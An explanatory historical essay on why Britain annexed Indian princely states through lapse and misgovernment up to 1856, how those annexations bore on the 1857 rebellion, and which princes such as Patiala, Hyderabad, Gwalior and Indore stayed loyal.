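# Why Britain Stopped Annexing India's Princely States After 1857 and Kept Their Rulers

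## The princely states and British power before 1857

The princely states were the parts of India that the British dominated but did not govern directly. Each had a hereditary ruler who taxed his subjects and ran his own courts but owed obedience to the power that governed the rest of India. Until 1858 that power was the East India Company, a London trading corporation with a royal charter from 1600 and, by the nineteenth century, a very large army. After that it was the British Crown. Up to 1856 the British annexed princely states when law or opportunity allowed and governed their land as part of British India. After the rebellion of 1857 they stopped annexing them, promised to preserve the remaining states, and kept most of them until leaving India in 1947.

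Many rulers of the princely states held titles such as raja ("king") or maharaja ("great king"), but the British called them "princes" to mark a rank below their own monarch, as the encyclopedia article *Princely States* explains. In 1889 Parliament defined "British India" as the territories within the Queen's dominions that she governed through the Governor-General, the head of British government there. It defined "India" as British India plus the lands of the princes under her suzerainty, that is, her supremacy over rulers who kept some powers of their own. The official Imperial Gazetteer of India, in its 1907 volume on administration, distinguishes the two kinds of territory more simply, by whose authority the courts sit under. Judges in British India held their powers under laws made by Parliament and the British authorities in India, while judges in Hyderabad held theirs from its ruler,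 the Nizam.

### How many states, and how large

Hyderabad, in the centre of the southern peninsula, covered 82,698 square miles, about the size of Great Britain, and had more than eleven million people in 1901. *The Power Behind the Throne* (Keen 2003) mentions a much smaller state, Veja-no-ness, in the western peninsula of Kathiawar, which had three-tenths of a square mile and 184 inhabitants. Sixteen of the "states" in the Gazetteer's list for Central India had no land, only chiefs with guaranteed cash incomes.

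The number of princely states depends on what counts as a state and where one draws India's borders. The Gazetteer counts nearly 700. The Indian States Committee (1929), three men whom the British government appointed to examine its relations with the princes, counted 562. Of these, 327 were estates and other minor holdings, most of them in Kathiawar and neighbouring Gujarat. Fewer than a hundred rulers had real powers to tax and to judge cases.

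| Date of figures | States | Area | Population | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1856 | no agreed count | two-fifths of India | one-third of India | estimate |
| 1901 | nearly 700 | about 770,000 sq. miles | about 64 million | with the states of Burma, without Nepal |
| 1901 | as above, plus Nepal | 824,283 sq. miles | 68,210,660 | with Burma and Nepal |
| 1921 census | 562 (counted in 1929) | 598,138 sq. miles, two-fifths | 68,652,974, one-fifth | without Burma |

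The estimate that the princely states covered two-fifths of India's land is fairly safe, but the estimate in *Princely States* that they held one-third of its people is probably too high. Nobody had counted India's population by 1856, and even the 1861 British census report, *Area and Population of the British Empire*, gives its Indian figure only as "a rough approximation". The states' borders hardly changed after 1857, yet the 1921 census found little more than a fifth of the population living within them. Much of the princes' land was desert, hill or forest.

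The states were also unevenly distributed. Rajputana, the dry country in the north-west, had twenty rulers, some from houses far older than the European presence in India. The neighbouring Central India Agency had 148 states and estates. In the south and in the Punjab, strong Indian rulers had absorbed their small neighbours before the British arrived. In central and western India the Marathas, a confederacy of warrior chiefs, were still fighting one another over territory when the British imposed peace in 1818. The British recognised whoever was in possession, without any general inquiry into titles, and the political situation was, in the Gazetteer's phrase, "in a moment petrified". Outside Rajputana few ruling houses dated from before the eighteenth century, so many dynasties that were called ancient were only about as old as the Company's own power. Rulers did not always share their subjects'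 religion. The Nizam was a Muslim with mostly Hindu subjects, and the Maharaja of Kashmir was a Hindu with mostly Muslim subjects.

### How a state became subordinate

The Mughals, a Muslim dynasty that latterly ruled from Delhi, had been the strongest power in India for two centuries, but their empire broke up in the eighteenth century. Provincial governors made themselves kings, and the Marathas spread across the centre of the country. The East India Company, which had come to trade, defeated the governor of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's land revenue. The Company now had a tax income and a disciplined army, and it hired out troops to Indian rulers who feared their neighbours.

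Under a subsidiary treaty, the East India Company promised to protect an Indian ruler from outside enemies and, in many cases, from rivals at home. It stationed a "subsidiary force" of its own troops, under British officers, in or near his territory. The ruler paid for these troops, either with an annual sum or by handing over districts whose revenue would cover the cost. He also gave up the right to make war and to negotiate with any other power, Indian or European, except through the Company. He kept his throne and, on paper, full control of his internal government.

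Awadh, a large and rich state in the north, accepted such a treaty in 1765 and by 1801 had ceded half its land. Hyderabad followed in 1798, the first of many under Lord Wellesley, the Governor-General from 1798 to 1805. Wellesley wrote in a despatch of February 1804 that he meant to put the principal states in "such a degree of dependence on the British power" that they could not join any dangerous alliance against it.

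The system's weak point was money, because the ruler owed the Company regular payments out of a revenue he could not predict from month to month. When he fell short, the Company faced mutiny among its unpaid soldiers, so it took land to secure the income. The Nawab of the Carnatic, in the south-east, ran up debts to the Company for its military help. The Company took over some of his districts, and in 1801 it took over the government of the whole country. Keen cites the historian Christopher Bayly, who finds it ironic that a system designed to limit British territory tended to extend it without limit.

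Protection also changed how rulers behaved. Sir Thomas Munro, later Governor of Madras, warned in 1817 that a subsidiary force tended to make any government that relied on it "weak and oppressive". A prince with British troops behind him had less reason to fear his subjects, and so less reason to govern them tolerably. If Munro was even partly right, the treaties caused some of the misrule for which the British later blamed the princes, though his opponents held the princes themselves responsible.

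At first the Company hoped to limit its commitments to a ring of protected neighbours. Lord Hastings, Governor-General from 1813, ended that policy. After a war in 1817–18 against the Marathas and bands of mounted raiders called Pindaris, he brought Rajputana and central India under British protection. The Company then dealt with each state separately and forbade the states to deal with one another. The conquest of Sind in 1843 and of the Punjab in 1849 removed the last Indian powers outside the system.

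### The Resident

The Company's representative at a ruler's court was called the Resident. In smaller states he was called a political agent, and one agent might cover several states. Keen, drawing on the historian Michael Fisher, explains that the Company could hardly send full ambassadors because it was a chartered body subject to the British Crown and also acknowledged the Mughal emperor as sovereign. Residents also cost less than ambassadors and caused fewer quarrels over ceremony.

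In practice, the Resident had considerable power. From 1792 onwards, some fifty-five states agreed by treaty to conduct their foreign relations only through their Residents. The Resident advised the ruler, reported on him, and built up a following among courtiers, officials and landholders. He also had immediate control of the subsidiary force, which was usually the strongest body of troops in the state, so his advice was hard to refuse. Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, who ruled Mysore in the late eighteenth century, foresaw this influence and took great care to keep a Resident out. In the early nineteenth century, opponents attacked or killed British political agents in Travancore, Nagpur, Poona and several other places.

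The treaties often gave a Resident no right to interfere inside a state, but in practice the Company seems to have intervened or stood back as it suited. In article 15 of its 1800 treaty with Hyderabad, the Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the Nizam's children, relations, subjects or servants, over whom he was absolute. Four years later it got the Nizam to accept its own candidate for chief minister, and in 1820 it appointed British officers to supervise the state's district administration. Elsewhere the Company stood back even when a ruler wanted its help. The rulers of Awadh and Gwalior asked for British troops and revenue officials to reform their governments, but the Company offered only the Resident's advice. In 1850, when a disputed succession led to civil war in Bahawalpur, on the edge of the Punjab, the Governor-General decided not to intervene as long as the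 fighting stayed inside the border, even if the chief whom the British had recognised lost his throne.

### Who decided policy

Before 1858, three authorities shared decisions about the princely states. The Governor-General, sitting with a small council in Calcutta, made war and treaties and instructed the Residents. The Company's Court of Directors in London, elected by the shareholders, drafted the orders to India and filled the appointments. The Board of Control, a government body that Parliament created in 1784, supervised the Directors, and its president was in effect the minister for India. The Board had to see every order before it went out and could rewrite it as it pleased.

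For sensitive business, including war and diplomacy, the Board sent its instructions directly to a Secret Committee, in practice the chairman and deputy chairman of the Directors, who had to pass the instructions on as if they were the committee's own. Secret despatches from India reached the Board through the same committee, without the other Directors seeing them. The Directors could still recall a Governor-General, and they recalled Lord Ellenborough in 1844 although the Board disapproved.

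The governor-general in Calcutta had considerable freedom because he was so far from London. By law, he needed London's express authority to start a war, except in defence of British or allied territory, or to guarantee a state's possessions by a new treaty. As governor-general, Wellesley largely ignored these limits, and London learned of his treaties too late to do much more than object.

The chain of command became simpler in 1858. A cabinet minister, the Secretary of State for India, inherited the powers of both the Board and the Directors. The Council of India advised him. It initially had fifteen members, eight chosen by the Crown and seven by the outgoing Directors from among themselves. He needed a majority of the Council to spend Indian revenue, but he could withhold papers on relations with the princely states, which belonged to the old "secret" class of business. In India, the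 Governor-General gained the additional title of Viceroy, a ceremonial title that Parliament never wrote into law, and came to personally run the department that dealt with the princes. TheViceroy in Calcutta and the Secretary of State in London could thus settle most questions about a ruler's future, subject to later intervention by Parliament.

### Treaty, grant and direct rule

Three kinds of relation are easy to confuse, partly because the British themselves moved between them.

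The Company's early treaties with Indian rulers were agreements between two parties, each able to bind itself, and an English court treated them that way. The Nawab of the Carnatic, also known to the British as the Nawab of Arcot, sued the Company in London for an account of the revenue it had collected from his lands. The court dismissed the case in 1793 because it held that the two had acted as states independent of each other, so their dealings were not a matter for a private lawsuit.

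A sanad is a written grant from a superior to a subordinate, so the holder's claim rests on what the superior chose to give. The British adopted the practice from the Mughal emperors and used sanads to recognise a ruler or confirm his rights. The difference from a treaty is not absolute, because a sanad could also place obligations on the issuer, as the jurist Sir Henry Maine pointed out. Far more states depended on grants and lesser agreements than on treaties. The Indian States Committee found that only forty had a treaty.

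Under direct rule, there was no prince, British officials collected the revenue, and British Indian law applied. The distinction was less clear in Kathiawar, where the British left many petty chiefs only a fraction of the power to judge cases and exercised the rest through their own officers, on the chiefs' behalf. A villager there might have had trouble telling this from direct British rule, but legally he did not live in British India.

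The labels applied to princely states mattered most when a dynasty was in danger. In 1819 Lord Hastings created the state of Satara from conquered Maratha land, under a treaty that ceded it to its raja and his heirs "in perpetual sovereignty". The Company had no obvious right to take the land back if the treaty was an agreement between sovereigns, but the land might revert to the Company if it had been a gift to a dependant. The Company took the second view in 1848, when it applied the doctrine of lapse. Under this doctrine, it claimed to inherit any dependent state whose ruler died without a natural heir or an adopted heir it had approved.

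### The 1857 rebellion and the transfer to the Crown

On 10 May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, north-east of Delhi. They marched to Delhi overnight, took the city, and proclaimed the old Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, their leader. He had been living there on a Company pension. Other garrisons across northern India mutinied in the following weeks. Landholders, townspeople and peasants joined the revolt in Awadh, which the Company had annexed the year before, and in many nearby districts. At Lucknow, the capital of Awadh, rebels besieged the British in the old Residency.

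Some princes supported the British with troops and supplies, some tried to stay neutral, and some fought them. British forces and their Indian allies retook Delhi in September 1857 and Lucknow in March 1858. Cartwright's *Indian Princely States* puts the reinforcements that Britain shipped from Europe at 40,000 men. Lakshmi Bai, the Rani (queen) of Jhansi, died fighting near Gwalior in June 1858. The Company had annexed her late husband's state in 1854. Scattered fighting went on into 1859.

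Parliament ended the Company's rule in August 1858 with an Act that transferred the Company's territories, revenues and powers of government to the Crown and made all its treaties binding on the Queen. The Indian States Committee read the Act as changing only the machinery of government, giving the Crown no power over the states that it had not already held through the Company. The British exiled Bahadur Shah to Rangoon, ending what remained of the Mughal sovereignty in whose name the Company had once claimed to act. Lord Canning, Governor-General since 1856, stayed on as the first Viceroy.

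## Annexation by lapse and for misgovernment, and its part in the 1857 rebellion

Lord Dalhousie governed India from January 1848 to the end of February 1856. In those eight years the Company took the Punjab, lower Burma, Nagpur, Awadh and several smaller states. It justified these annexations in three ways, each of which threatened different rulers.

Conquest was the simplest way to annex territory. The Company won a war and kept the land, as it did in the Punjab in 1849 and in Pegu, in lower Burma, in 1852. A ruler who kept the peace had little to fear from this. Lapse threatened any Hindu ruler who had no son, however loyal he was and however well he governed. Annexation for misgovernment could threaten a ruler even if he had an heir. The Company decided for itself what counted as misgovernment, and in 1856 it used this ground against the King of Awadh, an old ally.

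Berar, a cotton-growing province of Hyderabad, fits none of these. By 1853 the Nizam owed the Company about five million rupees for a force under British officers, and he signed a treaty assigning Berar to British management to cover the cost, though he remained its sovereign. According to *Lord Dalhousie's Administration*, a chapter of a Victorian history that generally supports him, Dalhousie admitted that no treaty required the Nizam to maintain this force in peacetime.

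### The argument for lapse

Under Hindu law a man without a son could adopt one. The adopted son inherited his property and performed the rites on which the father's welfare after death depended. Dalhousie accepted all of this. His argument for taking the state anyway went roughly as follows:

1. A ruler's throne is separate from his private property, and adoption by itself passes on only the property.
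2. The throne of a dependent state can pass to an adopted son only if the paramount power consents. Earlier overlords had required this consent, and the Company had taken their place.
3. The Company has not promised to consent.
4. If the ruler leaves no natural heir and the Company withholds consent, nobody has a right to the throne, and the territory reverts to the Company.
5. The Company ought to withhold consent, because annexation would give the people better government and make British territory more compact.

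The first four steps concern the Company's rights and the last concerns policy, so someone could accept the rights and still think it foolish to use them. The second step is the most doubtful, because a right to be asked for consent, and to be paid for it, does not obviously include a right to refuse and keep the state. Indian overlords had expected rulers to ask for consent, but they had also treated it as a source of income. In 1828 Sir John Malcolm, then Governor of Bombay, proposed that the Company do the same and charge a duty on successions by adoption.

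The argument did not cover Muslim dynasties, and Dalhousie did not apply it to every Hindu state. He accepted that the Company had no say over adoptions in independent states, which had never been subordinate to anyone. Tributary states had once answered to the Mughals or the Marathas and now answered to the Company. In those states he claimed a right to refuse consent to an adoption but thought it usually wise to give it. He thought the throne should never pass by adoption in states that the British had created or revived by their own grant.

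Banglapedia's *Dalhousie, Lord* gives the common view that earlier governors-general had tried to avoid annexation, while Dalhousie annexed wherever he legitimately could. The fullest reply to this view is the Duke of Argyll's *India under Dalhousie and Canning* (1865). Argyll had sat in the cabinet that decided to take Awadh, so he was also defending himself, but he worked from the official minutes, in which members of the government recorded the reasons for their opinions. He pointed out that the Directors had ruled in 1834 that consent to adoptions should be "the exception, not the rule". In 1841 the government in Calcutta resolved to give up no "just and honourable accession of territory or revenue". Before Dalhousie took office, the Company had also refused adoptions in the small western states of Kolaba and Mandvi and taken both.

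As Argyll says, Dalhousie did not invent the doctrine of lapse. But the doctrine had exceptions, and Argyll concedes that these left a great deal to the judgement of whoever applied it. Earlier governments had applied it unevenly. Dalhousie applied it routinely, and eventually to a state about as large as Great Britain.

### Satara, the model case

In 1839, twenty years after creating Satara, the British deposed its raja for breaking the treaty's conditions and put his brother Shahaji on the throne. Shahaji was childless, and the Governor of Bombay noted at the time that the state would probably lapse when Shahaji died, unless the government allowed an adoption.

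By British accounts, Shahaji governed well. He repeatedly asked for permission to adopt but never got it. On 5 April 1848, a few hours before he died, his household brought him a boy he had not previously considered, and he adopted the boy with full Hindu rites.

Sir George Clerk, by then Governor of Bombay, wanted to recognise the boy. He conceded that custom required British consent. But the Company had made its treaty with the raja and his "heirs and successors", and Clerk thought those words should mean what they meant to the people concerned, who counted adopted sons as heirs. He concluded that the Company could not justly use its power of consent to end the dynasty, whether or not annexation would be useful. J. P. Willoughby, a member of the Bombay council, replied that the Company had created Satara out of generosity, so the raja had only the rights the treaty gave him. In his view,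 the treaty let the raja's heirs inherit the throne but did not let the raja create an heir by adoption.

Dalhousie, who had been in India only a few months, agreed with Willoughby. He added that Satara lay between the two main military stations of the Bombay Presidency, that its revenue would be welcome, and that nobody knew anything about the boy's character. On 24 January 1849 the Directors upheld him by a large majority. They denied having given any pledge, "direct or constructive", to consent to an adoption. The family kept private property worth 1.6 million rupees and received a pension of 100,000 rupees a year.

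Argyll stresses that the dying raja asked for permission instead of claiming a right. This seems weak evidence, because a man who depended on British goodwill would probably have asked permission even if he thought he had the right. Clerk's reading of the treaty is the more serious objection, because if "heirs and successors" included adopted heirs, the Company had given a pledge after all. The case also shows that lapse had little to do with misrule. Nobody accused Shahaji of governing badly, so Dalhousie had to argue from the risk that his successor might.

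### Jhansi and Nagpur

The Company had a stronger legal case in Jhansi, a small state in Bundelkhand, south of the Ganges plain. In 1835 an earlier raja had adopted a son the day before he died, and the British had passed over the boy in favour of an uncle. Raja Gangadhar Rao, who died in November 1853, belonged to the branch of the family that had gained by that decision. He too adopted a boy the day before his death, and his widow, Lakshmi Bai, asked the British to recognise the child, but Dalhousie refused. He expected little profit from so small a state but thought annexing it would improve the region's administration. Colonel John Low, a member of his council with thirty years' experience at Indian courts, agreed that the rulers of Jhansi "were never sovereigns".

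Low took the opposite view of Nagpur, where the raja died in December 1853. The British had seized this large Maratha state in 1818 after its previous ruler attacked them, and had given part of it to a child of the family. By the Resident's account, that child grew up to be a drunkard who sold justice to the highest bidder. He left no son and had refused to adopt one, though the Resident had urged him to for two years. The Company therefore had no adoption to reject, and the question was whether his widow could still adopt, as family custom allowed.

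Dalhousie said he put the interests of Nagpur's people first, but he also wrote at length about cotton. Manchester's Chamber of Commerce had pressed him for new supplies before he left England, and Nagpur had some of the best cotton land in India. Low answered that the treaty put no limit on the succession, so the family should settle it by its own customs. He admitted that most people would be better governed under the British. But he warned that the conquest of Sind, the attack on Gwalior and the annexation of Satara had already shaken the confidence of allied princes, and that taking Nagpur would make them dread what might follow their own deaths. Low wrote this more than three years before the rebellion, so it is better evidence of alarm among the princes than later accounts.

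The Company then sold the late raja's jewels at public auction in Calcutta. The auction raised two million rupees, which went into a fund for his family, but even *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* concedes that Indians found the sale revolting.

### Karauli, where the Directors refused

Karauli was a small Rajput state that had paid tribute to the Marathas until they transferred the state to British supremacy in 1817. Its ruler adopted a son shortly before dying in 1852. Low, then the senior British officer in Rajputana, recommended recognising the boy, and Sir Frederick Currie, a member of council, agreed. Currie argued that the Company could take back Satara because it had been a British gift, but that the old Rajput states had never been the Company's to give.

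Dalhousie set out both sides and noted that Karauli, unlike the Maratha states, had "the claim of antiquity in its favour". He still thought the arguments for lapse were stronger on balance, and he referred the question to London. The Directors decided against annexation. They explained that their 1849 ruling covered a "dependent principality" like Satara, not a "protected ally" like Karauli.

The Directors did enforce a limit on the doctrine in Karauli, and Dalhousie's defenders cite the case as proof that the limit was firm. But Dalhousie himself leaned towards annexing Karauli, even though it was a tributary state, the class in which he thought it usually wise to consent to an adoption. *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* suggests that a few words from the Resident would have reassured any independent prince who was alarmed. That seems optimistic, because a prince who wanted to know whether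 he was a "protected ally" would have had to ask the government that stood to inherit his state.

| Year | Territory | Ground | Area in square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1849 | Punjab | conquest | with Pegu and part of Sikkim, nearly twice England and Wales |
| 1849 | Satara | lapse | about 3,060 |
| 1849 | Jaitpur | lapse | small |
| 1849 | Sambalpur | lapse | 9,000 |
| 1850 | Baghat | lapse | 36 |
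| 1852 | Udaipur, on the Bengal frontier | lapse | small |
| 1852 | Pegu | conquest | see Punjab |
| 1854 | Jhansi | lapse | about 1,570 |
| 1854 | Nagpur | lapse | 80,000 to 90,000 |
| 1856 | Awadh | misgovernment | about 24,000 |

Nagpur made up most of the land Dalhousie gained by lapse. The Udaipur in the table is a minor state, not the famous Rajput kingdom of the same name. The years for the smaller lapses come from *Doctrine of Lapse* (2022), an Indian college handout, and the area of Sambalpur from an 1856 gazetteer on The Victorian Web. Lists often differ by a year because some writers date a lapse from the ruler's death and others from the annexation. The Victorian Web's *India in 1856*, for example, puts both Jhansi and Nagpur in 1853.

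### Awadh, 1856

The Company could not use lapse against Awadh because its dynasty was Muslim and had plenty of heirs. It relied on the 1801 treaty under which Awadh had ceded half its land. In return for protection against "foreign or domestic enemies", the ruler had promised to govern better and to follow the advice of the Company's officers.

Governor after governor complained that he and his successors did neither. In 1837 Lord Auckland obtained a new treaty that allowed the Company to take over the administration of Awadh, provided it accounted to the king for any surplus revenue. The authorities in London disallowed the treaty. In 1847 Lord Hardinge gave the king two years to reform, but the Company was busy with wars elsewhere and did nothing when the deadline passed. In 1854 Dalhousie finally sent Colonel James Outram to Lucknow as Resident with orders to report.

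After four months there, Outram described a country in constant civil war. He put deaths by violence at more than 2,000 a year. Armed bands had burnt or plundered an average of 78 villages a year over the previous seven years. The king, Wajid Ali Shah, took little part in government. Outram had always favoured preserving Indian states, and he wrote that it pained him to recommend ending this one.

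Argyll thought the charge of misrule against Awadh's rulers unanswerable, but even he admitted that British protection had given them an impunity "which they could never have otherwise enjoyed". Munro had warned of this effect in 1817. The Company was therefore partly responsible for the misrule it now proposed to punish.

British officials disagreed more about how to intervene in Awadh than about whether to do so. Sir Henry Lawrence, one of the best-known defenders of Indian states, wanted to confine the king to his palace and govern in his name, without letting "a rupee" reach the Company's coffers. Colonel William Sleeman, an earlier Resident, also urged the Company to take over the government. Argyll calls this annexation under another name. He has a point, since the king would have lost all his power either way, but Lawrence's plan would have kept Awadh in existence as a state and its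 surplus revenue out of British hands.

Dalhousie proposed the still milder step of declaring the treaty of 1801 at an end and withdrawing the British troops. He expected the king's government to collapse without them and the king to accept British terms. He thought that the Company could not take over the government without the king's consent, and he wrote in 1855 that seizing it was "not warranted by international law". All four members of his council rejected this view. The cabinet in London sided with them, and its orders reached Dalhousie on 2 January 1856. He dropped his objections and carried out the orders. This is the annexation he is most often blamed for, although he had been more reluctant to use force here than in any of his others.

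Outram took a draft treaty to the king, Wajid Ali Shah, at the beginning of February. If the king signed away the government, he and his heirs would keep the royal title and a large income. If he refused, the Company would take the government anyway and guarantee him nothing. The king took off his turban and placed it in Outram's hands. He said that his rank was gone and that it was not for him to sign a treaty. He had three days to change his mind and did not. On 7 February Outram proclaimed that the government of Awadh belonged to the Company "exclusively and for ever".

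Critics of annexation spoke up well before the rebellion. The article *British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt* (2016) cites Commons speeches by the MP Erskine Perry in March and April 1856, a published defence of the dynasty by the deposed family's agent, and an 1857 pamphlet whose title was a question about whether Awadh's princes had governed any worse than the Company governed its own provinces. There was also a good legal objection, because the only treaty that would have allowed the Company to take over was Auckland's, which London had rejected. Even that treaty would have left the surplus to the king.

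### Did annexation cause the rebellion?

The case for blaming annexation for the rebellion begins with the army. Awadh supplied a large share of the sepoys, or Indian soldiers, in every regiment of the Bengal army. Sleeman estimated that at least 40,000 Awadh men served in the Company's three armies. The Bengal army mutinied fifteen months after the Company annexed Awadh.

Argyll replied that these sepoys had gained by annexation. Under the king, a sepoy's family could appeal to the British Resident for protection, which their neighbours could not do, but the appeal often did little good. Annexation brought everyone under British courts. Sleeman had reported in 1852 that the sepoys cursed the king's government and would welcome its end. Argyll added that most of them were high-caste Hindus with no reason to love a Muslim dynasty.

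Both arguments are weaker than they look. Once everyone had the same privilege, a soldier's family lost its advantage over its neighbours, and it could have resented that even if the courts improved. The mutineers also took a Muslim emperor as their leader, which weakens the argument about religion.

Argyll's account of how the mutiny started is much more convincing. In January 1857 a low-caste workman at the Dum Dum arsenal, near Calcutta, taunted a Brahmin sepoy that he would soon have to bite cartridges greased with cow fat, which would defile a Hindu, and pig fat, which would defile a Muslim. The story spread through the nearby regiments within days. When the government let the men choose their own grease, they began to suspect the cartridge paper instead. At Berhampore in February the 19th Native Infantry refused its percussion caps and seized its muskets in a night of panic. The men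 later petitioned to make their own cartridges, because "this is a religious question". The trouble did not reach a regiment in Awadh until May, a week before the rising at Meerut.

The soldiers' fears about caste explain the order of events far better than the fate of Wajid Ali Shah, since the trouble began hundreds of miles from Lucknow, among men who talked about cartridges. They may, however, have kept political complaints out of their petitions to British officers. Conquest did add to the army's grievances in one way. Most Bengal regiments had enlisted to serve only in India, and in 1852 one of them refused to cross the sea to the war in Burma. When the colonel at Berhampore lost his temper with the 19th, he threatened to send them to Burma.

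Annexation does more to explain why civilians joined the revolt than why the army mutinied. Awadh's talukdars, the great landholders who collected its revenue and kept armed followers, lost much of their position in 1856. Dalhousie had instructed his officials to deal directly with the villages wherever they could, a policy the British later reversed. Argyll stresses that the talukdars could take their claims to court, and that Awadh stayed quiet for a year. But the right to sue did little to make up for losing villages at once, and the talukdars may have been waiting for British power to falter. When it did, many brought their men into the revolt.

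Two of the rebellion's best-known leaders had grievances arising from lapse. In Jhansi, Lakshmi Bai fought the British after they had refused her adopted son's claim. Historians still dispute her part in the massacre of Europeans there in June 1857. Nana Sahib, who led the rebels at Kanpur, was the adopted son of Baji Rao II, the last Peshwa, or head of the Maratha confederacy. Baji Rao had surrendered in 1818 in return for 800,000 rupees a year, and the Company stopped paying when he died. The Company was probably within its rights. Its officials had described the pension as one for life, and Baji Rao had repeatedly begged them to provide for his family, which he would hardly have done if he had thought it hereditary. Nana Sahib still had a grievance, and he could use his family's famous name to recruit.

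But annexation did not always lead to revolt. The Company had annexed the Punjab only eight years before the rebellion, after two hard wars, and Dalhousie's officials had disarmed its chiefs and governed it much as they later governed Awadh. Yet in 1857 Punjabi troops helped the British retake Delhi. Pegu was so quiet that in March Canning brought a British regiment from Rangoon to Calcutta. There were conspiracies in Satara and Nagpur but no general rising. Awadh differed from these places in that its annexation was recent, its landholders were still armed, few British troops were stationed there, and mutinous soldiers were coming home to their villages.

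Annexation thus seems to explain much of the revolt in Awadh but very little of the mutiny that set it off. According to *British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt*, complaints from Company officials and from Awadh's deposed royal family helped persuade many Conservatives in London that British exploitation and westernisation had caused both the mutiny and the popular rising. The Conservatives came to power in February 1858, in time to write that belief into the Crown's first promises to India.

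## Which rulers stayed loyal in 1857, and the argument that they saved British rule

Most princes who still had thrones in 1857 did not join the rebellion. The British declared only ten of several hundred rulers to have forfeited their titles by rebelling, one of them the old emperor at Delhi. Lord Canning concluded that the states were worth keeping because they had checked the spread of the revolt.

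The British called a ruler loyal if he refused to side with the rebels and gave them whatever help he could. They judged him by what he did, regardless of how he felt about them. They also judged him separately from his army, so a prince could be loyal while his own soldiers were killing British officers. Some loyal rulers sent troops, money and supplies, while others kept their own territory quiet and waited. A few wanted to help but lost control of their armies.

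### Patiala and the road to Delhi

After the rebels took Delhi in May 1857, the British gathered a force at Ambala, about 120 miles to the north, and marched it down the Grand Trunk Road. For more than three months, the force's guns, ammunition and reinforcements came down the same road from the Punjab. The road ran through or beside the lands of three Sikh states, Patiala, Jind and Nabha, which had accepted British protection in 1809 because they feared Ranjit Singh, the Sikh ruler of Lahore.

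Maharaja Narinder Singh of Patiala sided with the British as soon as he heard of the outbreak. When the emperor wrote to ask for his help, Narinder Singh handed the letter to the British commissioner. He supplied about 5,000 men, most of whom guarded the road and the towns along it, and lent the government half a million rupees. The Raja of Jind went ahead of the British column to secure the road and served with his troops at the siege. Nabha's men helped to hold the town of Ludhiana and escorted heavy guns towards Delhi after a Gurkha battalion had refused to.

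British, Gurkha and Punjabi regiments did most of the fighting at Delhi, but the besieging army was too small to spare many men to guard a long supply line. If Patiala had closed the road, the siege would probably have failed, at least in 1857.

Evans Bell, a former Company official who campaigned against annexation, gave Patiala even more credit. In *The Empire in India*, a collection of his letters from 1861 to 1863, he attributed "the fidelity of the Sikh troops and the quiet of the Punjaub" to its ruler. This seems too generous. Three days after the rising at Meerut, British officers disarmed the sepoy regiments at Lahore, the capital of the Punjab, and then raised new regiments from men who had little liking for the Bengal army. Patiala's example must have helped with recruiting, but it was not the main reason the province stayed quiet.

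### Hyderabad under Salar Jung

Hyderabad was the largest princely state and lay between the British provinces of Madras and Bombay. The old Nizam died the week Delhi fell to the rebels, and his son, Afzal-ud-Daula, took over a government that had little money and many armed men in its capital. Lord Elphinstone, the Governor of Bombay, telegraphed the Resident: "If the Nizam goes, all is lost."

Salar Jung, the chief minister, kept Hyderabad quiet while still in his twenties. He had taken office in 1853, just after the old Nizam signed away Berar, and had spent four years repairing the state's finances. When preachers in the city called for a rising, he arrested some of them and posted guards he trusted. On 17 July 1857 several hundred men attacked the Residency. Salar Jung had warned the Resident, Colonel Cuthbert Davidson, who had guns ready and drove the attackers off, and no general rising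 followed.

The Nizam of Hyderabad's conduct was closer to neutrality than to the help Patiala gave. He did not lead an army against the rebels. The Hyderabad Contingent, which the British had taken Berar to pay for, fought on the British side in central India in 1858, but it took its orders from British officers.

The Nizam also had reasons to resent the British. Bell repeats a report, which he says reached Madras "from very good authority", that in August 1857 the Nizam complained in open court about the British refusal to recognise an heir to the last titular Nawab of the Carnatic. He reportedly remarked that they might next think of treating him the same way. The story is hearsay from a critic of annexation. If it is true, the Nizam stayed on the British side despite fearing them.

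### Gwalior, where the army deserted

Jayaji Rao Sindhia, the Maratha ruler of Gwalior, was about twenty-two in 1857. His state lay just south of Agra, across the main route from the Ganges plain to Bombay. It contained two armies: Sindhia's own and the Gwalior Contingent, a force of about 8,000 men that Sindhia paid for and British officers commanded.

The British had imposed the larger contingent in 1844, after defeating Gwalior's army. Lord Ellenborough, then Governor-General, explained his plan to Queen Victoria in letters that appear in *The British Crown & the Indian States*, the case that the Chamber of Princes, an official assembly of rulers, put forward in the late 1920s. He wanted to cut the state's "ill-regulated" troops and enlarge the force under British officers, and he expected this to give "full future security". But the contingent recruited from the same districts and castes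 as the Bengal army, and on 14 June 1857 it mutinied and killed several of its officers.

Sindhia helped the surviving Europeans escape to Agra. Then, with his minister Dinkar Rao, he kept the mutineers at Gwalior through the summer by paying them and making promises he did not intend to keep. This was perhaps the most useful thing he did for the British, because 8,000 trained men with artillery could have attacked Agra or joined the defenders of Delhi. They left only in the autumn, after Delhi had fallen. Tantia Tope, Nana Sahib's general, led them to Kanpur, where they beat a British force in November before Sir Colin Campbell, the British commander-in-chief, defeated them in December.

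When Tantia Tope and the Rani of Jhansi approached Gwalior, Sindhia marched out to meet them on 1 June 1858. Most of his army joined the rebels or refused to fight, his bodyguard suffered heavily, and he fled to Agra. British troops under Sir Hugh Rose retook Gwalior within three weeks and put him back on his throne. *The Golden Bull of India*, a Spectator article of February 1861, reports that he still remembered the desertion "with intense bitterness".

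### Indore, the disputed case

Tukoji Rao Holkar of Indore, another Maratha prince, had an experience similar to Sindhia's, but British officials disagreed about what it meant. On 1 July 1857 some of his troops opened fire on the British Residency at Indore. Colonel Henry Durand, the acting government agent for central India, held out for a few hours and then retreated with the other Europeans.

Holkar wrote to the British that his men had acted without orders. He refused the mutineers' demand to hand over the Christians who had taken shelter in his palace. Durand thought this came too late and believed Holkar had been waiting to see who would win. Sir Robert Hamilton, the permanent agent, returned from leave at the end of the year, examined the matter and took Holkar's side.

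The Chamber of Princes says that Hamilton acknowledged in open court that Holkar deserved a reward, and that Durand's "personal animosity" kept Holkar from getting it. The Chamber was an advocate for the princes, so it had reason to blame an official. The British did assure Holkar early on that he could adopt an heir, but they gave him no land comparable to what they gave Sindhia.

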